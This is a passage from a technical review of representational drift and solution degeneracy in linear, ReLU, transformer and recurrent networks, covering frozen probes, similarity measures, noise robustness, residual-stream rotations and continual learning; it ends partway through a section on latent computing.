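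All four kinds are general solutions, and the minimum weight-norm solutions are also least-squares solutions. Minimum representation-norm solutions usually are not, because weights from a sensor that never varied contribute nothing to the hidden activity on the training data, so minimizing the representation norm does not constrain them. The four kinds therefore cannot be placed in a single order from loose to strict. The two minimum-norm kinds are the same when the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.

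### An elephant in the hidden layer

Braun and colleagues trained networks on a small hierarchy of 16 items to show how little the task constrains a general solution. Each item, such as a pea, was a random input vector. Its target was a list of 31 ones and zeros that recorded whether the item was alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on. With 16 hidden units, the hidden activity for all the items is a 16 × 16 table. The researchers chose starting weights that made this table a picture of an elephant, then used gradient descent to reach an exact solution.

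The elephant remained, and the network still gave every item its correct place in the hierarchy. A linear readout can map any 16 linearly independent patterns to any 16 targets, so the patterns need not resemble the hierarchy. The elephant network's similarity matrix had a clear structure that a reader could easily mistake for a finding about the task.

In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar representations. This follows from the formula because, when the inputs are linearly independent, multiplying ONOᵀ by itself gives the matrix of similarities between the targets. Representations in the minimum weight-norm solution reflected both the hierarchy and the accidental similarities between the random inputs. In both solutions, the activity of individual units looked unstructured.

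### A random walk and a frozen probe

A network's weights can also keep changing while staying on the solution manifold. Braun and colleagues simulated random walks on this manifold for a regression task with six inputs, 16 hidden units, two outputs and four training examples. At each step of the least-squares walk, they added noise to both weight matrices, then used gradient descent to return to the manifold. For the minimum-norm solutions, they varied the rotation R randomly and calculated the weights from it. A linear probe fitted to the initial hidden activity soon had a large error, although the network's output did not change.

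The walks are only weak evidence about how a brain could keep performing while its code moves, because the simulation adjusts the readout at every step, either by gradient descent on the task or by a formula. In the parietal recordings, Rule and colleagues found that drift was partly confined and that one decoder could work for many days, whereas a free walk would soon make it fail. However, a walk among minimum representation-norm solutions rotates the code and keeps all the similarities, which is approximately what Eppler and colleagues observed in mouse auditory cortex.

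The stability–plasticity dilemma is the idea that a network must change its synapses to learn but hold them still to remember. Braun and colleagues also argue that this dilemma need not apply to the network as a whole, since many settings of the synapses implement the same function. This follows from the manifold. But a network can learn a new task without forgetting the old one only if the changes the new task requires lie along the old task's manifold, and the manifold's existence does not guarantee that they do.

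### Comparing two networks

Neuroscientists often compare a model with a brain using linear predictivity. They fit a linear regression that predicts one system's activity from the other's, and treat a good fit as a sign that the two process information alike. Braun and colleagues applied this method to pairs of networks on ten random walks. Some pairs computed the same function, and others computed different ones.

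On average, networks with the same function predicted each other only slightly better than networks with different functions did, and the kind of solution mattered more. Task-agnostic representations were good predictors, even of networks with a different function. Task-specific representations predicted task-agnostic ones worst, even when the function was the same. With two outputs, a task-specific representation occupies only two dimensions, so it cannot linearly predict all four dimensions that the training examples span and that a task-agnostic representation can occupy. A high score may therefore mean only that the predicting network keeps a lot of information its task does not need.

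Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by correlating their tables of similarities or distances between inputs. When either network was task-agnostic, this correlation fluctuated unpredictably during the walk, even if both networks computed the same function. Between task-specific networks, the correlation stayed constant, but it was below 1 when one network had minimum representation-norm and the other minimum weight-norm, because those two kinds of solution have different similarity matrices for the same function. Researchers who compare two trained networks rarely know which kind of solution each has.

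*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' result, although it seems to be the opposite, because the two papers define function differently. The 2026 paper defines functional similarity by the information about a task that two representations preserve, and representational similarity as the special case in which the task is to reconstruct the input. If two representations agree on the whole input, they agree on everything one can compute from it. Braun and colleagues define function by a network's answers alone, and two networks with identical hidden activity but different readouts preserve the same information and give different answers.

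### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Given this much freedom, it is puzzling that trained networks and brains so often have representations that reflect the task. Such representations may have advantages that the training error does not measure. Braun and colleagues test three possible advantages: generalisation, robustness to noisy inputs and robustness to noisy weights.

Generalisation depends on the product W₂W₁. In the one-unit network, a new input of 3 gives an output of 6 for every pair in the table. In larger networks, performance on new data can vary between solutions, but only because they respond differently to input directions that were absent from training, such as the pressure sensor. Choosing the best response to those directions fixes the product but not Q. The hidden activity on the training data therefore can't be used to predict how well the network will do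 on other data.

Input noise also acts through the product. If the input is 1 + ξ, the output is 2 + 2ξ, whether the weights are (1, 2) or (4, 0.5). In general, independent noise of variance σ² in each input adds

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖²

to the expected error. Least-squares solutions minimise this, and their hidden code is as free as that of the general solutions on the training data.

Weight noise acts on each layer separately. Suppose noise ε₁ disturbs the input weight and noise ε₂ disturbs the readout. The output becomes

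(w₂ + ε₂)(w₁ + ε₁) = w₂w₁ + w₂ε₁ + w₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₂.

The readout multiplies the noise in the input weight, and the hidden activity multiplies the noise in the readout. If the two noises are independent, each with variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is 0.050 for (1, 2), 0.040 for (√2, √2) and 0.163 for (4, 0.5). The last pair has the largest error because a change of 0.1 in its readout shifts the output by 0.4.

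For larger networks, with the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this quantity, so only they are the most robust to weight noise. A network under pressure to tolerate unreliable weights should therefore end up with a task-specific similarity matrix, and its hidden representations can then only rotate. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressure could explain why different brains and networks have similar representations, since synapses fluctuate and common training methods favour small weights. They describe this as a bias towards some solutions, not a general law. The pressure may also be mild, as the noise penalty for (1, 2) is only a quarter larger than the smallest possible.

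### Networks with a nonlinearity

Most artificial networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With a ReLU, most choices of Q no longer work, because the readout receives the activity after the ReLU and cannot undo a mixture made before the ReLU. In the one-unit network, the weights (4, 0.5) still give 2, but (−1, −2), which also gave 2 in the linear network, now give 0.

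Several exact changes remain:

- Permutation: two hidden units can trade places if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them.
- Rescaling: a unit's incoming weights can grow by any positive factor if its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, as in the move from (1, 2) to (4, 0.5).
- Duplication: a copy of a unit changes nothing if the original and the copy each have half the outgoing weight.
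- Silent units: a unit with outgoing weights of zero can respond to the input in any way at all.
- Unobserved inputs: weights from input directions that never occur in training can have any value.

Permuting units doesn't change the similarity matrix, but rescaling or duplicating some of them generally does. Silent units can add almost any pattern to the matrix.

Braun and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units from small initial weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. This is looser than keeping the outputs the same, because the ten output values can shift as long as the largest stays largest.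 But the exact changes in the list were enough to replace the task-specific similarity matrix with a task-agnostic one.

They next compared eight trained networks with altered versions that computed the same function. With almost no noise, none of the alterations raised the test error. Input noise harmed only the versions with altered weights from unobserved inputs, as the linear theory predicts, because noise activates those inputs. Weight noise harmed the rescaled versions and those with silent units more than the originals. A silent unit starts to affect the output once noise moves its outgoing weights away from zero. Versions with duplicated units did better because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

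So the contrast between input noise and weight noise carries over to at least one nonlinear network. The listed changes cover all solutions in certain cases where one network learns to copy another, but nobody has a complete description of the manifold for nonlinear networks in general, even with two layers.

### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain strong nonlinearities, but their internal representations can still change greatly while their outputs stay exactly the same. Each block reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back. The nonlinear steps happen inside the blocks, between a matrix W_in that reads from the stream and a matrix W_out that writes to it. Between blocks, the stream passes only through additions and a normalisation step.

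Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole stream without altering the model's output. With the stream written as a row vector x and the rotation as a matrix Q, the steps are as follows:

1. Multiply the embedding matrix, which turns words into vectors, by Q, so that the stream starts as xQ.
2. Replace each W_in by QᵀW_in. The block then computes xQQᵀW_in = xW_in, exactly as before.
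3. Replace each W_out by W_outQ, along with any constant that the block adds, so that its result z arrives as zQ and the sum is (x + z)Q.
4. Replace the final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next word, by Qᵀ times itself.

Plain RMSNorm narrows the allowed matrices from all invertible ones, as in the linear network, to rotations and reflections. It divides the stream by its length, which rotations and reflections preserve, so they can be applied before or after normalising with the same result. Turning (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), and both have length √10. The mixing that turned (3, 1) into (4, 1) in the two-unit network changes the length to √17, so the result would depend on the order.

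In real models, RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. The gains must first be moved into the next W_in, which leaves the function unchanged. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if the gains stay where they are, the only exact changes of this type reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, unless two coordinates have the same gain in every normalisation layer. He found no such pair in five public models.

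Older models often use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before it rescales them. Subtracting the average from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and rotating that by 90 degrees gives (1, 1). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), and subtracting the average then gives (−2, 2). The order matters because subtracting the average treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the subtraction into the preceding W_out and the embedding, and the gains into the following W_in. The remaining step is plain RMSNorm, which gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it.

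The rotation also has to be the same throughout the model, as *ARO* (2026) stresses, because every block adds to the same stream. Different blocks can have different rotations only if an extra matrix on the stream converts between them, which adds some computation at run time. Ashkboos and colleagues accepted the extra computation because they wanted to compress models. They rotated the stream at each block so that its first coordinates carried most of the variation, then deleted the last coordinates. Only the deletion changes the model's outputs. With 25 percent slicing and no further training, OPT 66B kept 99 percent of its performance on a set of standard tasks, Llama-2 70B kept 96 percent and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87 percent.

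Engineers now routinely use the exact rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) uses it to run models with four-bit numbers, and *TopK-Guided* (2026) rotates a model once in advance, then sets small activities to zero to save computation.

The rotation damages a frozen probe as much as the random walk does. A probe with weights p computes xp from the stream before the rotation and xQp after it. Anyone who knows Q can repair the probe by replacing p with Qᵀp. Sweeney tested more limited changes, which reorder coordinates and flip signs. Across seven models, the raw output scores moved by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error, but lists of the ten most important coordinates for a behaviour had no overlap before and after. He also moved an adapter, a small set of learned weight changes, for judging whether film reviews are positive. Its accuracy was 94.5 percent in the original model and 94.4 percent after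 the correct conversion. When the conversion reordered the coordinates but left out the sign flips, accuracy fell to 52.3 percent, no better than without the adapter.

The weights inside the blocks can also change in some ways without affecting the output. An attention head, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, compares vectors called queries and keys. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every comparison unchanged. Some ways of encoding word positions restrict the choice of matrix, but simple rescaling still works with the common rotary encoding. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds that swapping whole heads also leaves the output unchanged.

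### Which solutions training reaches

Training would not necessarily find every solution that exists. Braun and colleagues deliberately leave the learning algorithm out of their analysis, and they had to construct the elephants.

Networks with the same function can respond differently to further training. In the one-unit network, if the output is too high by e, the gradient of half the squared error is e·w₂ for the input weight and e·w₁ for the readout. The input weight therefore changes more at (1, 2), where the gradients are 2e and e, while the readout changes more at (4, 0.5), where they are 0.5e and 4e. A small training step changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂², so the network at (4, 0.5) corrects its error about three times as fast as the one at (1, 2). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows the same for transformers, where rescaling queries against keys preserves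 the output but can change which heads have the largest gradients.

These differences can steer training towards particular solutions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, this method minimises the training error plus a small penalty on the squared size of the gradients. When the targets contain noise, the gradients never vanish, so the penalty still differs between solutions with the same error. For the one-unit network, the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂² and favours (√2, √2).

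Ziyin and Chuang prove that in deep linear networks this penalty leaves only representations that are the same up to rotation and overall scale. The result holds for networks of different widths and depths, even if they receive differently transformed versions of the same data. Almost all solutions lack this property, so training would select a tiny part of the manifold. But the proof assumes that training reaches the minimum of the combined objective, with a very small learning rate, and that the remaining errors are independent of the input. The last condition fails if the network cannot fit the pattern in the data exactly, and the representations can then differ. Weight decay, a common method that directly penalises large weights, often favours a different balance between layers.

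Results from nonlinear networks are mixed. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) examined thousands of recurrent networks and found that networks with equal performance on the same task can have very different internal solutions. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes tasks for which ordinary training keeps producing one typical solution. Its method found others only by penalising each new network when its activity could be predicted from that of earlier networks. The linear theory also leaves open whether a network that has reached a solution stays there or keeps moving along the manifold as training continues.

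## Networks that keep training after they have learned

Training can keep changing a network's weights long after the average error has stopped falling. In stochastic gradient descent, the updates average to zero at the minimum of the error, but individual examples still shift the weights slightly in different directions. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated how these shifts change the hidden layer's representation over time.

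Their network is linear and has two layers, like that of Braun and colleagues. It learns to reproduce its n inputs at its n outputs through a hidden layer at least n units wide. It trains on one random example at a time. Weight decay of strength γ leaves the hidden code free only to rotate or reflect.

### Movement off the solution manifold and along it

Weight decay is also why single examples keep changing the weights. If the inputs have a variance of 1, the best compromise between accuracy and small weights is to output 1 − γ times the input. At γ = 0.04, every output is 4 percent too small. Large inputs produce larger errors, which push the weights up, while for small inputs the effect of weight decay is stronger than that of the error and pulls the weights down. Without weight decay, the network would reproduce every input exactly, so no example would change the weights.

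Pashakhanloo and Koulakov split each update into two parts. One part takes the weights off the solution manifold. The average error is higher there, so later updates pull the weights back, and they end up hovering around the manifold. If ρ is their distance from it in some direction, its variance settles at

⟨ρ²⟩ = η⟨g²⟩ / 2λ,

where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient from a single example in that direction and λ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the error rises.

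The other part runs along the manifold. All solutions there are equally good, so nothing pulls the weights back and the steps add up to a random walk, or diffusion. This part is zero on the manifold itself and grows in proportion to ρ once the weights have left it. A typical step along the manifold is therefore proportional to ηρ. Its square is proportional to η²ρ², and since ρ² is itself proportional to η, the rate of diffusion grows with η³. For normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1 in every direction, the rate is

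D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ).

After t steps, the hidden representation of an input has rotated by a mean squared angle of about 2Dt, where D is the diffusion coefficient. Doubling the learning rate multiplies D by eight, and doubling a small γ multiplies it by about sixteen.

The movement can be extremely slow. In one simulation, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used ten inputs, a learning rate of 0.005 and γ = 0.04. With these values, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹¹ steps for a typical turn of one radian, compared with fewer than 700,000 if the learning rate and γ were both 0.1. To measure such small movements, they trained more than 10,000 copies of a network from the same starting weights, each on different random examples.

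This diffusion only rotates the code, apart from small fluctuations in lengths and angles. As in the random walks of Braun and colleagues, a frozen probe becomes less accurate while training keeps the readout aligned. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* uses a related model to compare this with a network whose readout is frozen while its hidden weights drift at random. That network's performance degraded badly, but its hidden weights also no longer received a learning signal, so the frozen readout may not account for all of the decline.

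### Frequent inputs

In the part of the mouse brain that processes smells, the representations of familiar odours drift more slowly than those of unfamiliar ones. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov found the same pattern when they made one input, a, appear with probability α among random background inputs b. For many inputs and a small α, the rates are

D_a ≈ D₀(1 + 7α/4) and D_b ≈ D₀(1 + 3α),

where D₀ is the rate without the frequent input. If a makes up a tenth of the examples, its representation drifts about 10 percent more slowly than the others. If it makes up half of them, the corresponding formula for larger α puts its rate at 46 percent of theirs.

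Both rates are higher than D₀, so repetition slows the drift of the frequent input only relative to the others. The background inputs now appear less often, and their representations fluctuate more in length. Training on the frequent input corrects its representation more often, which keeps its fluctuations small. Steps along the manifold are proportional to the distance from it, so a representation that fluctuates less also diffuses more slowly.

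Fluctuations account for only part of the difference. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov suggest that the code also tends to rotate around an axis close to the frequent input's representation, so that representation moves less than the others, just as a place near the pole moves less than one on the equator when the Earth turns.

### Inputs that the task ignores

Weight decay is not the only source of these pushes. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows that inputs which a network has learned to ignore can keep its code moving. His simplest case is a one-layer network with Oja's rule, which changes each weight according to the activity on either side of it. The network learns to keep the m directions in which its n inputs vary most and to discard the rest. After it has learned this, an input with a kept part x∥ and a discarded part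 x⊥ changes the weights W by

ΔW = ηWx∥x⊥ᵀ.

Each example changes the weights by the product of the part of the input the network keeps and the part it discards, so the weights don't change when either part is zero. Suppose the network keeps temperature and discards humidity, with both measured from their averages. A hot and humid day then changes the weights, but a hot day with average humidity does not. Each change adds a little humidity to the code. Later examples remove it, but by then the code has rotated slightly.

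If every kept direction has a variance of 1 and every discarded one a small variance v, the rate is

D ≈ η³v²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8.

The code drifts faster when the discarded inputs vary more or when there are more of them. Pashakhanloo found the same dependence in three other linear networks with different architectures and learning rules, and in simulations of a nonlinear network that outputs a position on a ring. In the ring network, the hidden units' preferred positions changed while the similarity matrix stayed stable.

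The formula also suggests how to tell this drift from drift due to random noise in the synapses. A larger m gives the code more directions to rotate in but leaves fewer ignored inputs to cause drift. Pashakhanloo tested this on images of handwritten digits compressed to 20 dimensions. Drift first increased with m, then fell to zero when the network kept all 20. With strong synaptic noise, drift increased with m throughout. In his model, drift from synaptic noise is proportional to η, while drift from ignored inputs is proportional to η³, so at a small learning rate even weak synaptic noise can hide the effect of the ignored inputs.

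van der Veldt and colleagues cite this work as evidence that learning new tasks speeds up the drift of old ones. But the ignored inputs in these simulations arrive mixed with the relevant ones, and Pashakhanloo did not study inputs from a separate context. The same review describes an experiment with the opposite result, in which mice that explored new environments showed slower drift in their code for a familiar one.

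### Drift towards sparser codes

The random walks described so far have no preferred destination. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) argue that a long period of directed movement comes before the random walk. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next, and added random noise to every weight update. The error soon stopped falling. Over a much longer period, more and more hidden units became inactive for every input, and the units that stayed active responded more specifically to particular places. Eventually the number of active units and their specificity settled too, while individual units went on changing their preferred places.

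The cause is that some parts of a solution manifold are flatter than others. Ratzon and colleagues illustrate this with two weights x and y and the error

L = (xy)².

Every point with y = 0 is a perfect solution, but the error rises more steeply on either side when x is large. If noise moves the weights from (3, 0) to (3, 0.1), the gradient there is (0.06, 1.8), so the next update mostly brings y back towards zero but also makes x slightly smaller. Moving to (3, −0.1) shrinks x by the same amount, so noise in either direction moves the weights towards the flatter region. An inactive ReLU unit creates this kind of flatness because a small change to its incoming weights leaves its activity at zero.

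Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with various tasks and learning rules, and nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow, directed movement of the representations. Plain gradient descent without noise produced no further change. When the noise was in the target outputs, fewer units became inactive, though activity still became sparser. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* compares several kinds of noise in image networks. Dropout of whole units, which switches off random units during training, produced the drift most like that in mouse visual cortex.

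In four sets of hippocampal recordings, Ratzon and colleagues also found that as animals got used to an environment, fewer cells were active or place-selective, and each carried more information about place. A fifth set, from mice with six to nine days of earlier experience, showed no such trend.

*Stability through plasticity* reaches a similar result without any bias in the walk. The model's neurons have a lowest and a highest activity, and sparse codes are common because many weight settings produce them. Suppose the activities of two neurons, each between 0 and 5, must add up to 4. If both neurons respond, their input currents must lie on a line between (4, 0) and (0, 4), which is 5.7 units long. If one neuron supplies the whole 4, the other's input can be anything below zero. If inputs can go as low as −100, these solutions form two lines of 100 units each, or 97 percent of the total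 length. A walk that covers all solutions evenly will therefore usually be at one where a neuron is inactive. A tighter limit on the weights can make codes in which more neurons respond the more common ones.

In simulations, networks that had drifted this way tolerated noise in their weights better, and learning new associations disturbed old ones less. But neurons that do not respond to small changes provide no gradient to learn from, and networks with large weights could store fewer new associations. The proposed remedy, shifting the neurons' inputs back into the responsive range before each new association, works in the model. However, the calculation uses all the inputs at once, and it is unclear how a brain could do the same.

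In a 2026 conference abstract, *Representational drift helps neural networks find stable and sparse solutions*, Poungtubtim, Brady and Serences report a later test in recurrent networks that hold a visual stimulus in memory. As the networks drifted, their activity became sparser and their memories more distinct. The networks also became more robust to noise and longer delays. This supports the link between drift and robustness, but comparing earlier and later networks cannot show whether the drift caused the improvement.

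### New tasks in sequence

Most of these models are trained on a single task. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) instead trained networks on a sequence of tasks and tracked the representation of the first. For images, they used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with four main stages, and trained it on 20 tasks in sequence. Each task was to distinguish five classes of ImageNet photographs. After every task, they showed the network the same held-out images from the first task. They avoided a common type of normalisation that stores running averages of the training data, because changes in those averages could have been mistaken for drift.

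They compared ordinary training with three methods of preventing forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation anchors the weights. It adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ F_k(θ_k − θ*_k)²

for each earlier task, where θ*_k is the value of weight k after that task, F_k is an estimate of how important the weight was and λ sets the strength. Learning without Forgetting, a form of output distillation, keeps a copy of the network from before each new task. On the new images, the updated network's scores for the old classes have to stay close to those of the copy. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training, in this case 300 per class.

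These methods restrict movement along the solution manifold to different degrees. In the one-unit network, moving the weights from (1, 2) to (4, 0.5) leaves the output unchanged, so replay permits it. Weight anchoring penalises the change in each weight separately, so it penalises this move even though the two changes cancel.

| Method | What it constrains | Task performance | Representation of the first task |
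|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing from earlier tasks | New tasks learned, old ones quickly lost | Changed along with forgetting |
| Weight anchoring | Important weights | Later tasks learned poorly | Almost fixed |
| Output distillation | Scores for old classes on new images | Old tasks kept better than in ordinary training, new ones learned | Drifted at an intermediate rate |
| Replay | Performance on stored examples | Best retention overall, new tasks learned | Drifted steadily as tasks accumulated |

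van der Veldt and colleagues had predicted much of this pattern. They reasoned that anchoring weights counteracts drift, while replay and constraints on outputs allow it. Si and Qin do not present their results as a ranking. The anchoring penalty was so strong that the network hardly learned the later tasks, and they did not match the methods for retention, new learning or the total movement of the weights. They also told the network which task each test image belonged to, and they trained ten networks per condition but never varied the order of the tasks.

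### Which parts of the code moved most

With both replay and output distillation, the later stages of ResNet-18 changed faster than the earlier ones. Si and Qin attribute this to later stages having more task-specific features.

The similarities between images were much more stable than the activity patterns for single images. Under replay, the centred kernel alignment (CKA) between the similarity matrices of successive checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97 in stages 2 to 4, and it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Much of the drift therefore resembles a rotation of the whole code, as in the linear theory, but the relations between images also changed, because CKA declined.

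Stage 1 had the most stable activity patterns, but its CKA was only about 0.64 even between successive checkpoints and varied greatly between networks. This may be because most images produce a similar overall pattern in stage 1. That shared pattern would keep the correlation between checkpoints high, but CKA removes whatever all images have in common. Stage 1 could therefore rank as the most or the least stable stage, depending on the measure.

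Si and Qin's recurrent network had 256 hidden units and learned 18 cognitive tasks in sequence. Some tasks required it to respond in the direction of a stimulus or in the opposite direction, and others to compare two stimuli or remember one over a delay. Ordinary training left accuracy on most earlier tasks near chance. Replay with 300 stored trials per task kept almost every accuracy at 0.95 or above. The few exceptions included accuracies on tasks that required a response towards the stimulus, measured just after the network had begun to learn the opposite response.

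Despite this retention, the representation of the first task changed steadily. Si and Qin measured its correlation between checkpoints in four ways, shown here for the checkpoints furthest apart, with 17 tasks between them in the sequence:

| What they correlated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each unit's average activity over a trial, across units | About 0.63 |
| The full trajectory of all units through the trial | 0.59 |
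| The pattern across units at one moment | Between 0.43 and 0.59 |
| Each unit's activity over time | About 0.43 |

A unit's average activity thus changed less than the timing of its activity within the trial. Part of this difference may come from the measures, since a correlation over time ignores a unit's average level and gives barely active units the same weight as very active ones. The order of events within the trial also remained recognisable, because activity in one phase, such as the response, stayed more similar to activity in the same phase at later checkpoints than to activity in other phases.

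Weight anchoring and output distillation did not work reliably enough in the recurrent network for a comparison, so the evidence for differences between methods comes only from ResNet-18. In both networks, training could adjust the readout with every new task, so high accuracy on the first task does not show that the changes in representation lay in the null space of the original readout.

### Holding the old code in place

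Strong weight anchoring stopped both drift and new learning, but it also restricted the weights in many other ways. To isolate the effect of a fixed code, Si and Qin kept replay and added a penalty on changes in the representation itself. After the first task, they stored the activity r₁ that a set of images from that task produced in stages 3 and 4. For the later tasks, the network minimised

L_replay + λₐ⟨‖r − r₁‖² / ‖r₁‖²⟩,

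where r is the current activity and the fraction stands for the squared displacement relative to the typical squared size of the original activity. The weights could change freely as long as these images continued to produce nearly the same activity.

As the anchoring strength λₐ increased, the first task's representation drifted less and accuracy on that task stayed the same, but the network became worse at learning new tasks. Si and Qin measured how well the network learned new tasks by its best validation accuracy on each one during training, averaged over tasks.

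It makes sense that penalizing changes in hidden activity hinders learning new tasks, because preserving that activity constrains the weights much more than preserving the answers does. In a linear network with ten hidden units and one output, keeping the output for an old input places one condition on the weights, while keeping its hidden activity places ten. Stages 3 and 4 of a standard ResNet-18 produce about 75,000 numbers per image, but a five-class task only requires the correct class to have the highest score. The penalty applies equally to changes that would alter the answer and to changes in the readout's null space, which don't affect the output. New tasks need the same weights, so each unnecessary condition leaves less room for learning them.

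### Whether drift helps learning

Anchoring the code impaired learning, but this does not mean that drift improves it. Si and Qin acknowledge that their penalty changes the optimisation problem and may block useful weight changes for reasons unrelated to drift. A different way of anchoring might suppress drift while impairing learning less. They consider their result consistent both with drift supporting later learning and with drift being an unavoidable consequence of the weight changes that new tasks require.

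The linear theory gives a reason to doubt that displacement itself is useful. If the hidden code of a linear network rotates and the readout rotates to match, the gradients for any new task rotate in the same way, so plain gradient descent learns the task exactly as fast as before. The diffusion that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov describe consists of such rotations, so it should neither help nor harm later learning.

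Drift that changes more than the orientation of the code can have both good and bad effects. In the model in *Stability through plasticity*, drift protects old memories but can make new ones harder to acquire unless a separate mechanism makes neurons responsive again. Si and Qin's finding that networks with more drift learned better concerns a different situation. They restricted how far the old code could move while the network was learning, whereas *Stability through plasticity* tests how well a network can learn after its code has already drifted.

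van der Veldt and colleagues consider drift a by-product of combining stability with plasticity and see no obvious benefit from it for keeping old tasks. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a similar proposal by Devalle and colleagues, in which storing new memories continually overwrites synapses and makes drift unavoidable. A possible benefit concerns loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn over a long series of tasks. Methods against it often reset weights or pull them towards their starting values. van der Veldt and colleagues expect these methods to produce drift when combined with replay, but the improvement in learning could then come from the resets and not from the drift.

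Si and Qin propose experiments that vary drift while matching retention, performance on new tasks and the distance the weights travel. These could test whether drift itself counters loss of plasticity over long sequences of tasks. A further control would continue training on the first task alone for the same number of steps, to separate drift caused by new tasks from drift caused by gradient noise alone.

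## Recurrent networks whose task variable is spread over many neurons

In the networks of the previous section, training kept adjusting the readout as the hidden code moved. A readout with fixed weights can also keep working if it sums over so many neurons that their separate changes cancel. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) describes a class of recurrent networks in which this happens and the conditions for it.

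### Encoding and embedding weights

Their theory assumes that a few latent variables carry the computation. One of them might stand for an animal's position or for an item in memory. No neuron holds such a variable alone. It is a weighted sum over all N neurons,

κ = (1/N) Σ n_i r_i,

where r_i is the activity of neuron i and n_i is its encoding weight. The latent variable in turn drives each neuron through an embedding weight m_i. Without outside input, and as long as κ changes slowly, the activity of neuron i settles at

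r_i = tanh(m_i κ).

The function tanh is nearly a straight line for small inputs and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. With several latent variables, each variable has its own two sets of weights, and each neuron adds up the inputs from all the variables. Dinc and colleagues call the variables a latent processing unit if their future depends only on their own values and the network's inputs, and if, given enough neurons, the weights could be chosen to make them follow any dynamics.

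The embedding weights m and encoding weights n together determine the strengths of ordinary synapses. With one latent variable κ, the synapse from neuron j to neuron i has strength m_i n_j / N. A neuron's embedding weight therefore determines its tuning, or how its activity depends on κ, and its encoding weight determines its influence on κ. A neuron with m = 1 and n = 0 follows κ closely but does not help maintain it.

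Dinc and colleagues added 100 neurons of this kind to a network that had learned a memory task. They then connected all the neurons at random, with weights that varied about twice as much as the original weights. Stimulating the original neurons changed what the network remembered, but stimulating the added neurons did not, although they were also tuned to the memory.

A probe fitted for accuracy may draw on both groups, because both carry the information. If the added neurons later change their tuning, the frozen probe becomes less accurate, but the network's memory is unaffected. A decoder that uses only the encoding directions may be less accurate at first, but drift affects it less.

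### The drift theorem

To model drift, Dinc and colleagues change each embedding weight from m_i to m_i + Δm_i and leave the encoding weights alone. Single neurons then respond differently to the latent variables, while the readout keeps its old weights. They prove that small changes leave the dynamics of the latent variables approximately the same if the changes are either purely random or orthogonal to the encoding weights, so that Σ n_i Δm_i = 0 for every latent variable. The theorem assumes that the network's weights come from a probability distribution in which the product of an encoding weight and an embedding weight has a finite average.

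The equation for the latent variable shows how the number of neurons enters. For one variable without input,

τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ n_i tanh(m_i κ),

where τ is the time constant of a neuron. To a first approximation, drift changes the right-hand side by

(κ/N) Σ n_i s_i Δm_i,

where s_i is the sensitivity of neuron i, which is 1 when the neuron is inactive and close to 0 when its activity has levelled off.

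If the Δm_i are independent and average zero, the terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum divided by N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the changes are orthogonal to the encoding weights, the terms cancel completely when all neurons are equally sensitive and leave a remainder when their sensitivities differ. But if each Δm_i is proportional to n_i, every term is positive or zero, and the sum divided by N stays the same however many neurons there are.

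For example, suppose four weakly active neurons have encoding weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Raising all four embedding weights by 0.2 changes the latent variable's drive by κ(0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2)/4 = 0. Raising the first two and lowering the last two by 0.2 changes it by 0.2κ, and the change would also be 0.2κ in a network of four million neurons with this pattern.

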